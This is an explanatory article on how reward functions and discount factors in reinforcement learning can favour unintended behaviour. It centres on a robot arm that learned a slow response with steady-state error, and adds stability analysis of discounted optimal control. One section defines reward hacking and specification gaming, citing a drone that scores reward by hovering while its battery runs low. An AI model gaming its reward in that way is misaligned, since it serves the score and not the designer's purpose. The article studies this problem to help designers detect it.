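# Reward functions that do not match the designer's intention: the robot arm that learned a slow, inaccurate response

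## What does a reward function tell a learner to do?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and the reward function is the formula that produces it. This formula is the designer's main way of stating the task. Writing a good one is harder than it looks, because a formula that seems to summarise the task fairly can still give its highest score to behaviour the designer would reject, and the program learns only from the score.

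### The learning loop

A learner might control the motor that turns a robot arm. Perhaps fifty times a second, it reads the *state*, here the arm's angle and speed, and chooses an *action*, a voltage for the motor. The arm moves, the learner reads the new state, and the reward function turns the result into a number, the reward. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the rewards.

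An action that pays now may cost more later. A hard push gets the arm to its target sooner but makes it harder to stop. For this reason the learner maximises the *return*, a sum of all the rewards to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest return.

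Suppose a run lasts three steps and earns rewards of −10, −4 and −1. (Rewards in control problems are often penalties, so the best possible score is zero.) With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is −10 − 3.6 − 0.81 = −14.41. Another run starts slightly better but ends worse, with rewards of −9, −4 and −3. Its return is −15.03, so the first run is better. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first run's return is −12.25 and the second's is −11.75, so the second run is better. The reward function is the same in both cases, so a learner's incentives depend on the reward function and the discount factor together.

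The main reason to discount rewards, according to Engel and Babuška (2014) in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, is that it keeps the infinite sum finite. A penalty of 1 at every step forever adds up to −10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and to minus infinity without discounting. The discount factor also sets a horizon, since rewards far enough ahead hardly count. It has to be close enough to 1 for the horizon to cover the whole movement, but smaller values make learning faster. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, introduces discounting partly "for mathematical convenience" and finds it troubling that the simple form of the learning equations depends on it. In both accounts, the discount factor reflects little of what the designer believes about the task. A designer who wants an arm to stop at the right angle presumably wants that as much in the tenth second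 as in the first.

### How engineers judge a movement

A robot arm that hangs straight down and must turn 90 degrees to become horizontal may overshoot and wobble before it comes to rest. Control engineers call all the motion before the arm comes to rest the *transient*. The *settling time is* the time the arm takes to come close to its final position, commonly within 2 per cent, and stay there. If the arm comes to rest after turning 85 degrees, the missing 5 degrees are the *steady-state error*.

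Settling time is measured relative to the arm's final position, not the target, so an arm can settle in half a second and stay in the wrong place. A designer normally wants both a quick transient and no steady-state error, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. Steady-state error is a risk for an arm that works against gravity. The motor has to keep pushing to hold the arm still, and if the policy supplies slightly too little voltage near the target, the arm sags until the forces balance.

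### The quadratic cost and how it travelled

In optimal control, engineers look for the control rule with the lowest total cost over time. Recht describes reinforcement learning as optimal control for a system whose dynamics, the way actions change the state, are unknown. In this view, a reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so it was natural for people who trained learners on machines to borrow the costs that control engineers already used.

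The best-known of these belongs to the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. It is "linear" because the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, and "quadratic" because the cost consists of squares. Engel and Babuška write it as

$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (x_d - x_i)^T Q\,(x_d - x_i) + u_i^T P u_i$$

where $x_i$ is the state at step $i$, $x_d$ the desired state and $u_i$ the action, while $Q$ and $P$ are tables of weights. For an arm that must stop at the angle $\varphi_d$, the cost of one step usually comes down to three terms:

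$$q_\varphi(\varphi_d - \varphi)^2 + q_\omega\,\omega^2 + p\,u^2$$

The reward function's squared terms penalise the distance from the target, the speed $\omega$ and the voltage $u$. An error of 10 degrees therefore incurs a hundred times the penalty of an error of 1 degree.

The cost uses squares mostly because they make the problem easy to solve. Recht observes that the machine determines the dynamics but the engineer is free to choose the cost, and so may as well choose a tractable one. A quadratic cost is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Random disturbances raise the total cost but do not change which actions are best. When the engineer knows the linear system and plans over an unlimited time, the best controller is a fixed multiple of the state, $u = -Kx$, and standard algebra gives $K$ from the weights. None of this implies that squared error measures what anyone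 cares about. To get the desired movement, the engineer adjusts the weights, checks the response against the specification and adjusts again.

The formula implies that if the machine needs constant effort to hold its target, and effort is penalised, the behaviour with the smallest total penalty uses less voltage but leaves some steady-state error. Engel and Babuška point out this side effect, which is a reason to be careful with $P$.

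Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the quadratic cost early. By 1992 learners had some striking successes, including a championship-level backgammon program, but no proof covered problems with continuous states and actions. Bradtke, in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*, started with LQR because its theory was well developed and because the total future cost of a linear policy is exactly a quadratic function of the state, so a learner can represent it without error. Bradtke added a discount factor and presented an algorithm that needs no model of the system and provably converges to the optimal controller, if it starts with a stable controller and explores enough. In a simulation of a flexible beam with 20 state variables, the algorithm had to estimate 231 parameters. After eight rounds of improvement, its controller was about as close to optimal as the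 computer's precision allowed.

Bradtke acknowledged that the proof requires the learner's representation of the cost function to match the form of the true one exactly, and that a nonlinear machine does not meet this condition. An arm under gravity is nonlinear because the pull on the joint changes with the angle. Researchers still used the quadratic reward for such machines, but Engel and Babuška object that the original reason for it no longer applied. LQR uses a quadratic cost because the problem then has an exact solution. A reinforcement learner works numerically whatever the formula, so "no such reason exists in RL". Engel and Babuška found no argument for the quadratic reward in the literature beyond the parallel with LQR.

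A quadratic reward helps the learner because it changes with every small movement and so gives information at each step. A reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise gives no information until the arm happens upon the target. The classical advice was to reward the goal and leave the route to the learner. Later researchers, whom Engel and Babuška cite, argued that richer rewards speed up learning. But faster learning does not guarantee a good final movement, and Engel and Babuška wrote in 2014 that the choice of reward's effect on that movement had hardly been studied.

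### Intention, return and learned behaviour

The designer's goal, the optimal policy and the trained machine's behavior can differ, and most of the confusion about misbehaving learners comes from treating them as the same thing.

The *intended behaviour* is what the designer wants, judged by the designer's own criteria, such as coming within half a degree of the target in under a second. A quite different behaviour may have the highest return. A real learner also has a limited number of trials and a limited model, so it may never find the optimal policy, which is the one with the highest return. The *approximation error* is the distance between the optimal policy and the one the learner ends up with.

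An experiment with simulated cars shows how much the last distinction matters. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained a car to keep a set gap behind another that drove at constant speed. The quadratic reward penalised error in the gap, commanded acceleration and abrupt changes in acceleration. For comparison, they separately computed the optimal solution, which reduced the gap error to less than a thousandth of a millimetre and scored −9.12 over the run. The learner, a deep-learning algorithm called DDPG, settled with a gap error of 27 centimetres and scored −9.24.

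By total score, the quadratic reward ranked the accurate solution above the one the learner found, but the scores differ by little more than 1 per cent, so it penalised the learner only slightly for missing the better solution. An engineer who saw only the 27 centimetres would not know this and might well blame the squares. However, Wang and colleagues report totals without discounting, while DDPG trains on the discounted return, and discounting can change a ranking, as the three-step example showed. The comparison therefore does not prove that the learner alone was at fault, but it does show that a bad result is poor evidence about the reward until someone has worked out the best policy under that reward.

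If the wrong behaviour earns the highest return, the designer has to change the reward formula or the discount factor, and more training may only bring the learner closer to that behaviour. Longer training or a better model may be enough when the right behaviour earns the highest return but the learner hasn't found it.

### The names of the problem

Researchers distinguish the *proxy reward*, which a learner trains on, from the *true reward*, which would express what the designer wants. Often nobody has written down the true reward, and it exists only as the designer's judgement of the result.

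*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, applies the term whenever the proxy fails to preserve the true reward's order of preference. Order is the right criterion because multiplying every reward by ten changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies. Taken strictly, though, the definition is very broad. One pair of policies in the wrong order is enough to meet it, so probably few handwritten rewards would pass. Ranking errors matter when they involve policies the learner might actually reach.

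*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts mistakes in reward functions into three kinds. The designer may include the right considerations but give them the wrong weights, as when a traffic reward overvalues short journeys relative to gentle acceleration. The reward may also measure the wrong quantity, or measure the right quantity over too small an area. A quadratic reward for a robot arm has to weigh angle against speed, so wrong weights are the obvious mistake to suspect.

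*Reward hacking*, also called *specification gaming*, occurs when a learner gains proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the designer's purpose. Skalse and colleagues define it formally, based on whether a gain in proxy return can mean a loss in true return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that is rewarded for covering an area with a signal, and earns that reward by hovering near the users while its battery runs dangerously low. Training strengthened the hovering because it scored well, so the drone needed no cunning, despite the word "hacking". The same text recommends that designers log the real measures of the task separately from the reward, because the reward can rise while performance on the task gets worse.

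*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates reward hacks caused by flawed scoring from those in which the scoring is reasonable but the environment contains a loophole, such as a simulator bug that lets the learner skip the task. Designers can fix the first kind by changing the reward and the second by repairing the environment. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. Both kinds differ from *goal misgeneralization*, which Shah, Varma and colleagues describe in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In that case, a learner receives correct rewards in training but still picks up a different goal, which goes unnoticed until circumstances change.

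Engel and Babuška studied a robot arm with one joint, one motor and a reward with two terms. This is about as simple as a learning problem in robotics gets, but the arm's behaviour still disappointed them. Did the wrong movement score highest under their reward, or did the learner fail to find the right one? How could a designer discover such a mismatch beforehand or prevent it, and what would the drawbacks be?

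## What did the robot arm learn, and why did its designers object?

Engel and Babuška, both at the Delft Center for Systems and Control in the Netherlands, studied how a quadratic reward affects the movement a learner acquires. They chose a small machine that other researchers could easily copy. A motor turns its single joint, moving a 4.2-centimetre link with a 55-gram weight at the tip. The link starts hanging straight down, and the learner has to raise it to the horizontal "with a fast transient and no steady-state error", without being given the weight's mass.

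### The arm and its reward

The angle $\varphi$ counts from the upright position, so the arm starts at $\pi$ radians (180 degrees) and its target is $\pi/2$ (90 degrees). It moves according to

$$J\dot\omega = Mgl\sin\varphi - \left(b + \frac{K^2}{R}\right)\omega + \frac{K}{R}\,u$$

The left side is the arm's inertia times its angular acceleration. The first term on the right is the pull of gravity, which is zero while the arm hangs down and greatest when it is horizontal. The second term slows the arm in proportion to its speed $\omega$, and the third is the motor's push at voltage $u$. The learner has no access to this equation.

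Every 0.02 seconds the learner picks a voltage between −10 and +10 volts. The constants in the paper imply that holding the arm horizontal takes about 4 volts. The motor can therefore lift the weight in one swing and keep it there, so a weak motor does not explain the arm's slow, inaccurate response.

A trial lasts 2 seconds, or 100 steps, after which the arm returns to its starting position. One experiment consists of 200 trials, less than seven minutes of arm time, and the learner starts each experiment from scratch. Engel and Babuška ran 50 experiments with each reward function and averaged the results. They describe no hardware, so they probably simulated the arm. Bayiz and Babuška simulated an arm with identical constants in *Nonlinear Disturbance Compensation and Reference Tracking via Reinforcement Learning with Fuzzy Approximators*, a paper for the same 2014 congress.

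The quadratic reward for each step was

$$\rho = -5\,(\varphi_d - \varphi)^2 - 0.1\,\omega^2$$

where $\varphi_d$ is the target angle, and $\varphi$ and $\omega$ are the angle and speed that the arm has reached by the end of the step. The weights of 5 and 0.1 bring the two quantities to roughly the same range, since the arm's speed in radians per second is a much larger number than its error in radians.

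Engel and Babuška left out the penalty on voltage to avoid the steady-state error it would cause. Without that penalty, the reward reaches its maximum of zero only when the arm stands still at the target, so a designer checking the formula would find nothing obviously wrong.

### How the learner improved its policy

The learning method was the *model-learning actor-critic*, which Babuška and several colleagues had published in 2012. It has three parts, and all of them keep changing during training. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates the return that the policy will earn from any given state. The *process model* predicts which state will follow if the learner applies a certain voltage. After each step, the method computes

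$$\delta = r + \gamma V(x') - V(x)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, and $V(x)$ and $V(x')$ are the critic's estimates for the old state and the new one. If $\delta$ is positive, the step went better than the critic had estimated, and the method raises the estimate for the old state. To improve the actor, it uses the process model to calculate how a slightly different voltage would change the next state, and the critic to calculate whether that change would raise the return. It then shifts the actor's voltage in the better direction. Small random changes to the voltage make the arm visit states it would otherwise miss.

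Engel and Babuška represented all three parts by *local linear regression*. The program stores past observations and estimates a value for a new state by fitting a linear formula to the nearest ones. This works quickly with little data, but the policy it produces is approximate.

### A fast approach, then a lasting error

After training, the arm swung quickly until it was close to horizontal, but stopped short of the target and stayed there. The steady-state error averaged 0.1416 over the 50 experiments. The paper's table gives no unit, but the paper measures angles in radians everywhere else, which would make the error about 8.1 degrees. An error of that size is 9 per cent of the whole movement and leaves the weight about 6 millimetres from its target position.

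Researchers commonly judge training by its *learning curve*, a plot of the total reward per trial, and this one showed no sign of a problem. With the quadratic reward, the curve's rise time, which Engel and Babuška define as the time it takes to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its final improvement, was 20 seconds of arm time, or 10 trials. After 136 seconds, or 68 trials, the curve stayed within 5 per cent of its final level. By this measure, learning was complete with about two thirds of the trials remaining. Engel and Babuška accept that the learner "learns well" but find the result "not acceptable from a control-theoretic point of view".

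The designers write that the error "comes as a surprise", because they had already removed the voltage penalty, the one known reason for the arm to hang low.

### Two policies and two ways of adding up

To find the cause, Engel and Babuška compared the rewards that two policies collected during a trial. Policy 1 slows the arm down earlier and leaves it well short of the target. Policy 2 gets the arm there faster, with an error too small to matter. They totaled each policy's rewards over the trial, with and without discounting, and split the running totals into a part for the angle and a part for the speed.

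Without discounting, Policy 1 has the higher total reward for almost the whole trial. Its arm brakes slightly sooner than Policy 2's. The difference is so small that Engel and Babuška had to enlarge the plot to show it, but because the penalty depends on the square of the speed, braking sooner reduces it by a large amount. Policy 1's lead then shrinks because its arm is in the wrong place and receives the same small penalty at every step. Policy 2 must eventually overtake it, but in this example that happens only after step 100, when the trial is already over.

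With discounting, Policy 2 never overtakes. Discounting limits the total of all the future penalties for standing in the wrong place, and here that total is smaller than what Policy 1 saved at the start. Making the trial longer would not change the order. (How the two sums come out this way is a matter of arithmetic, which the next section works through.)

The learner trains on the discounted sum, so it "may favor slower responses with a steady-state error" over faster ones with no error, which Engel and Babuška call "highly undesirable". They add that the cost function of the linear quadratic regulator does not have this problem, because it adds up cost over infinite time without discounting, so a lasting error of any size eventually outweighs any early reduction in cost.

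Policy 1 is worse than Policy 2 on both of the designers' criteria, speed and accuracy, so choosing it would not trade one for the other, as engineers are used to doing. Its one advantage is that the arm moves more slowly in the first fraction of a second, which nobody had asked for.

Engel and Babuška explain that learning is too slow with a very low penalty on speed, or none, while a heavy penalty makes the arm sluggish. The speed penalty was therefore there largely to help training, but the learner cannot distinguish a training aid from part of the goal, and it maximises the sum of both. Engel and Babuška remark that animal trainers are familiar with a similar interaction between the desired behaviour and the success of the training.

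### Changing the shape of the reward

The obvious remedy would be to adjust the weights. Engel and Babuška advise against relying on it, because nobody can know the right weights in advance and a low speed weight harms learning. A weight also multiplies large and small values by the same factor, so it does nothing about the way squaring magnifies the large ones. They changed the shape of the formula instead and tested two alternatives:

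$$\rho_{\text{abs}} = -\left(q_\varphi|\varphi_d - \varphi| + q_\omega|\omega|\right)$$

$$\rho_{\text{sqrt}} = -\left(q_\varphi\sqrt{|\varphi_d - \varphi|} + q_\omega\sqrt{|\omega|}\right)$$

$q_\varphi$ and $q_\omega$ are the weights on angle and speed. Both formulas make small errors count for more relative to large ones. To show by how much, Engel and Babuška scored one typical movement, learned with the quadratic reward, using all three formulas. They measured how much of the total discounted penalty came from the first ten steps or so, while the arm was still far from its target. They then trained new learners with each reward.

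| Reward | Share of penalty from the first ten steps or so | Mean steady-state error | In degrees, if the unit is radians | Learning curve: rise time | Learning curve: settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | over 90% | 0.1416 | 8.1 | 20 s | 136 s |
| Absolute value | about 60% | 0.0452 | 2.6 | 60 s | 142 s |
| Square root | about 40% | 0.2492 | 14.3 | none (unstable) | none (unstable) |

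The absolute-value reward cut the mean error by about two thirds and typically produced faster movement than the quadratic reward. Learning started more slowly, with the curve taking 30 trials to rise instead of 10, but it settled after 71 trials, close to the quadratic curve's 68. Engel and Babuška judged the absolute-value reward the best of the three overall. Wang and colleagues later found the same ranking in their simulated cars, where an absolute-value reward cut the gap error from 27 centimetres to 3 millimetres.

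Engel and Babuška call the error of the typical movement learned with the absolute-value reward "negligible", which fits poorly with a mean error of 2.6 degrees. A few bad experiments may have pulled the mean up, or most of the arms may have missed by a degree or two. The paper gives no measure of spread, so readers can't tell which. The improved reward might still not be good enough for a machine that has to come within half a degree of its target.

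The comparison also changes both the shape of the penalty and the relative weight of speed. Engel and Babuška mention no new weights for the alternative formulas, so presumably they kept 5 for error and 0.1 for speed. Consider an arm that is 1 radian from its target and moving at 10 radians per second, a plausible speed in mid-swing. The penalty for error is 5 under both the quadratic and absolute-value rewards, but the penalty for speed falls from 10 under the quadratic reward to 1 under the absolute-value reward. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the weaker speed penalty, in which case a quadratic reward with a lower speed weight would have produced it too. Engel and Babuška report no run with such a reward.

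On average, the square-root reward produced the least accurate arm, even though it gives the lasting error the largest share of the total penalty. Putting more emphasis on accuracy does not help if the learner cannot reliably learn from the reward. In some experiments the arm stopped almost exactly on target, while in others it kept oscillating or came to rest in the wrong place. Learning was so unstable that Engel and Babuška gave no rise or settling time. They write that the reason "is unknown" and leave it to future research.

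### Limits of the experiment

These results come from a single one-joint arm that always had the same starting position and target. Engel and Babuška used one learning algorithm and report one pair of weights. They call the arm "simple yet representative", which is fair for a motor working against gravity, but the results provide little evidence about machines with many joints or learners that use large neural networks.

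The two-policy comparison shows only that the reward can rank a bad movement above a good one. Engel and Babuška do not say how they obtained the two policies, and they did not calculate the optimal policy, so a third policy that is fast and accurate might score higher than both. The learner could then have missed that policy for reasons unrelated to the reward. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, attribute lasting errors in learned controllers to approximate policies and limited training time, a rival explanation that needs its own section.

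The arm's physics make that explanation plausible. Gravity's pull on the joint barely changes near the horizontal, so holding the arm 8 degrees too low takes only about 0.04 volts less than holding it at the target. If a policy applies nearly the same voltage throughout that region, a tiny inaccuracy in the voltage is enough to produce the whole 8-degree error.

Engel and Babuška do not report the discount factor they used. This is the most inconvenient omission, because their argument depends on the value and they had chosen the arm so that others could repeat the experiment. Other work on the same machine offers little guidance. Bayiz and Babuška used 0.97, with a different reward and steps of 0.03 seconds. *Symbolic Method for Deriving Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (Alibekov, Kubalík and Babuška, 2016) used 0.99999 for a pendulum with the same constants, but its quadratic reward had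 no speed penalty.

With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 5 per cent of an immediate one. With 0.99999, it counts for 99.9 per cent, and the discounted sum would be close to the undiscounted one for many trial lengths. Policy 2 would then overtake after all if the trial went on long enough. Engel and Babuška must have used a value low enough to prevent this, but anyone who wants to check their result has to guess what it was.

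## Why did a lasting error cost so little?

Engel and Babuška explain the ranking of their two policies with plots of running totals, but they do not give the penalty for the error itself. The penalties below are calculated from their published weights, 5 for the angle and 0.1 for the speed. The calculation also needs a discount factor, and 0.97 is a reasonable guess because Bayiz and Babuška used it for the same arm.

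### The price of an error and the price of speed

The arm starts 1.571 radians from its target, which gives a penalty of 5 × 1.571², or 12.3, per step. An arm at rest with the average error of 0.1416 radians receives a penalty of 5 × 0.1416², or 0.10, per step. The starting error is 11 times as large as the lasting one, but its penalty is 123 times as large because the error is squared. Under the absolute-value reward, the penalties are 7.85 and 0.71, which differ by the same factor of 11 as the errors.

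Squaring the error also weakens the incentive to remove what remains of it. At the start of the swing, moving a hundredth of a radian closer to the target raises the reward by 0.16 per step. When the arm is 0.1416 radians away, the same movement raises it by only 0.014, and the gain keeps shrinking as the arm gets closer. Under the absolute-value reward, the gain is 0.05 at every distance.

The reward function penalizes high speed more heavily than a small lasting error. An arm that swings up in about ten steps, or a fifth of a second, has to average nearly 8 radians per second. It starts and ends at rest, so its top speed is roughly twice the average. The penalty for one step is 0.1 × 15², or 22.5, at 15 radians per second and 19.6 at 14. The difference of 2.9 equals the penalty for standing 8 degrees too low for 29 steps.

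### Adding up a permanent penalty

Suppose the arm comes to rest after ten steps and stays 0.1416 radians short of the target for ever. With a discount factor of 0.97, the total penalty for the miss is

$$0.10\sum_{k=10}^{\infty}0.97^k = 0.10\times\frac{0.97^{10}}{1-0.97} \approx 0.10\times 24.6 \approx 2.5$$

The total penalty for a permanent miss is therefore smaller than the 2.9 that the arm saves by going slightly slower for a single step. Discounting reduces this saving to about 2.5 by the sixth step, which makes the two nearly equal, but going slower for two steps saves more than the penalty.

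With the absolute-value reward, the same miss adds 0.71 × 24.6, or 17.4, to the penalty, while the slower step reduces it by 0.1, so the ranking reverses by a wide margin.

Slowing only one step makes the comparison artificial, because an arm that stops short usually moves differently throughout. Suppose one arm speeds up evenly for five steps, slows down evenly for five and stops on the target. A second arm follows the same pattern at speeds 9 per cent lower and stops 0.1416 radians short. Its squared speeds are 17 per cent lower, which reduces its speed penalty by 12.8 after discounting. Its angle penalty is 2.7 higher during the movement and 2.5 higher in total afterwards, so its total reward is still more than 7 higher than the first arm's. Under the absolute-value reward, its speed penalty is only 0.6 lower, and its total reward is at least 16 lower.

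Neither comparison shows that missing the target is the best available behaviour, because an arm could also keep its speed low and still reach the target by taking a few more steps.

The result depends heavily on the assumed discount factor. The table gives the total penalty for the same lasting error, counted from the tenth step, at several discount factors.

| Discount factor | Quadratic reward, until the end of a 100-step trial | Quadratic reward, for ever | Absolute-value reward, for ever |
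|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.99 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 64 |
| 0.999 | 8.5 | 99 | 701 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 9.0 | no limit | no limit |

### What the end of a trial does

Without discounting, the total penalty for a lasting error would grow without limit, but a trial lasts only 100 steps. If the arm comes to rest off target at the tenth step, the remaining 90 steps add a penalty of 9.0. An inaccurate movement therefore scores better over the trial than an accurate one if it reduces the penalty on the way up by more than 9.0.

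Policy 1, the one that stops short, kept its undiscounted lead to the end of the trial, so if it missed by about the average error, it must have saved roughly 9 or more at the start. Engel and Babuška did not report the discount factor, but the plots give a hint. For discounting to make the lead permanent, the early saving has to exceed the total in the "for ever" column. At 0.999 that total is 99, but the speed penalty for a whole trial stays below 80 in their plots, so the saving on speed could not have been large enough. Their discount factor was probably around 0.99 or lower.

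Engel and Babuška also say that cutting the return off at the end of a trial has "a great influence" on the policy learned. This is less certain than the effect of discounting. The critic's updates rely on its estimate of all future rewards, and their published outline of the algorithm contains no instruction to set this estimate to zero at step 100. A program that followed the outline would have estimated an endless discounted sum, even though each trial lasted only two seconds. In any case, with a discount factor of 0.97, the cut removes only about 6 per cent of the penalty for the miss.

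The length of the planning horizon matters more for methods that actually plan a fixed number of steps ahead. In *Finite-Horizon Discounted Optimal Control*, Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2020) prove a stability result for such methods in which the designer can adjust both the discount factor and the number of steps.

### When the best policy runs away from the target

Discounting can do worse than reverse the order of two movements. It can make the optimal policy itself one that no designer would accept, and a system with a single number as its state is enough to show it:

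$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k$$

Without control, the state $x$ doubles at every step. The controller chooses $u$ to bring $x$ to zero, and each step adds $x^2 + u^2$ to the total cost. As with the arm, the cost is lowest when the system rests at its target.

For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the lowest possible total cost from state $x$ has the form $px^2$ for some number $p$. That total must equal the cost of the present step plus the discounted total from the next state:

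$$px^2 = \min_u\left[x^2 + u^2 + \gamma p\,(2x+u)^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the best action, and with it the next state:

$$u = -\frac{2\gamma p}{1+\gamma p}\,x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \frac{2}{1+\gamma p}\,x_k$$

Putting this action back into the first equation leaves a quadratic equation for $p$:

$$\gamma p^2 + (1-5\gamma)\,p - 1 = 0$$

With no discounting, $p$ is 4.24 and each state is 0.382 times the last, so the system settles quickly. With $\gamma = 0.25$, $p$ is 2.56 and the state grows by 22 per cent per step, so after ten steps it is seven times as far from the target as at the start. The state neither grows nor shrinks when $\gamma p = 1$, and the quadratic equation then gives $\gamma = 1/3$. When $\gamma$ is below 1/3, the optimal policy lets the state grow for ever.

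With $\gamma = 0.25$ and a start at $x = 1$, the runaway policy has a total cost of 2.56, compared with 3.76 for the policy that settles quickly. Approximation error can't explain the difference, because no learner is involved. The runaway policy has a lower total cost because it uses less effort at the start and the penalty for the growing state arrives late. That penalty grows by about half at each step, but its weight in the sum falls by three quarters.

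Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017) give the general reason in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*. Multiplying the state and the action at step $k$ by $\sqrt{\gamma^k}$ moves the discount from the sum into the system's dynamics. If $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself and $B$ how the action changes it, the discounted problem for $A$ and $B$ is the same as the undiscounted problem for $\sqrt{\gamma}A$ and $\sqrt{\gamma}B$. At $\gamma = 0.25$, the system whose state doubles at every step becomes one whose state stays the same. The optimal controller is right for this rescaled system, but it is not guaranteed to stabilize the real one. You, Molu and Abraham (2025) derive the same equivalence for continuous-time systems in *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?*.

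A finite score is therefore not evidence that the real system is stable. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the discounted cost is finite exactly when the system scaled by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ is stable. The real state may therefore grow by any factor below $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ per step while the cost stays finite. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the state can grow by about 1.5 per cent per step, reaching more than four times its starting value within 100 steps.

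The control theorists Ku, Athans and Varaiya described this conflict in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (1977). They studied systems whose parameters change at random, as in some models of an economy. They found a range of uncertainty in which an optimal rule exists only with discounting, but the system is unstable under that rule. They rightly advised checking stability separately. They also wrote that the conflict disappears when the parameters are certain, but the doubling system shows that this is wrong.

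Choosing the weights more carefully doesn't always solve the problem either. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) proves this for a system with two state variables, one of which doubles at every step. For any positive weights on state and effort, and any discount factor below one quarter, there is a way to connect the motor so that a stabilising controller exists but the optimal controller under discounting leaves the system unstable. With a discount factor that low, a designer who doesn't know how the motor acts on the system can't choose weights in advance that guarantee stability.

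The doubling system's objective penalizes effort, whereas the arm's reward has no penalty on voltage. Without the effort penalty, the best action in the doubling system would be $u = -2x$ at any discount factor above zero, and the state would reach its target in one step. The example therefore shows what discounting can do, but it is not a model of the arm.

### Stable, but in the wrong place

Discounting can also make a system settle near its best operating point instead of on it, which looks much more like the arm's behaviour. Gaitsgory and colleagues computed optimal control for a simulated chemical reactor, where the goal was to make as much as possible of one product. The reactor settled within about a thousandth of the best operating point with a discount factor of 0.999, and visibly further away with 0.9 and 0.8.

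The reactor is only loosely comparable to the arm, because its objective function does not penalize distance from a target. Presumably, reaching the state that yields the most product later requires producing less now, and discounting makes that trade-off less worthwhile.

Control theorists call this weaker guarantee *practical stability*, which means that the system ends up in a neighbourhood of the target that the designer can shrink by changing a parameter. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves it for a broad class of nonlinear systems, with the discount factor as the parameter. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to systems with random disturbances, proving that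 the state keeps returning to the neighbourhood. Ordinary stability holds under stronger assumptions, but a designer who knows only that the discount factor is "close to 1" has no guarantee of zero error.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

*Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) examines when the discounted optimal controller stabilises the real machine, a question that has precise answers for linear systems. An engineer who knows the machine can calculate how the controlled system behaves. But a learner usually has only an estimate of the optimal cost, so the paper looks for tests based on that estimate.

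The older tests use the fact that the optimal cost from the present state, $V(x)$, equals the cost of this step plus $\gamma$ times the optimal cost from the next state. The optimal cost therefore falls from one step to the next only if this step costs more than $(1-\gamma)V(x)$, which is 3 per cent of $V(x)$ when $\gamma = 0.97$. If the optimal cost falls everywhere, the system must be approaching its target.

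In the table, $Q$ and $R$ are the weights on state and effort, $P$ is the matrix for which $V(x) = x^TPx$, and $K$ is the optimal controller, with $u = Kx$. The sign $\succ 0$ means the expression gives a positive number for every nonzero state. The column for the doubling system gives the test results for the example above, and the last column gives those that de Brusse and colleagues report for a system with two state variables.

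| Test | Doubling system: stable for | Two-variable system: stable for |
|---|---|---|
| $Q + (\gamma-1)P \succ 0$ | $\gamma$ above 0.75 | not reported |
| $K^TRK + Q + (\gamma-1)P \succ 0$ | $\gamma$ above 1/3 | $\gamma$ from 0.97 |
| $\gamma^2PBR^{-1}B^TP + Q + (\gamma-1)P \succ 0$ | $\gamma$ above 1/3 | $\gamma$ from 0.30 |
| Exact answer | $\gamma$ above 1/3 | $\gamma$ below 0.02 or above 0.12 |

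The first test uses only the state's share of the present cost, and the second adds the cost of effort. Both are safe but can be far too cautious. Under the second, a designer would have to use at least 0.97 for a machine that is stable from just above 0.12. The third test, which is new, does not require the optimal cost to fall at every step. Its proof shows that a state that failed to shrink would contradict the equation for $P$. De Brusse and colleagues also give an exact test, which checks whether $V$ plus a correction term falls.

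Their two-variable system settles slowly when left alone. With a discount factor below 0.02, the optimal controller does almost nothing, and the system still settles. Between 0.02 and 0.12, the optimal controller makes the system unstable, and above 0.12 the system is stable again. Raising the discount factor can therefore make things worse, although a value close enough to 1 always stabilizes linear systems of this kind.

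De Brusse and colleagues then looked for the stabilising controller closest to the unstable optimum. From the starting state they plotted, its discounted cost was less than 0.1 per cent above the minimum, and 16 other starting states gave similar results. Another of their methods, which minimises an upper limit on the cost, produced controllers whose costs were up to 30 per cent higher.

The tiny difference is reassuring because a designer can get stability with almost no loss of discounted score. It is also worrying, because the score barely distinguishes a controller that keeps the machine under control from one that doesn't, so a learner that gets within 1 per cent of the best score could have found either.

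### Why discount at all?

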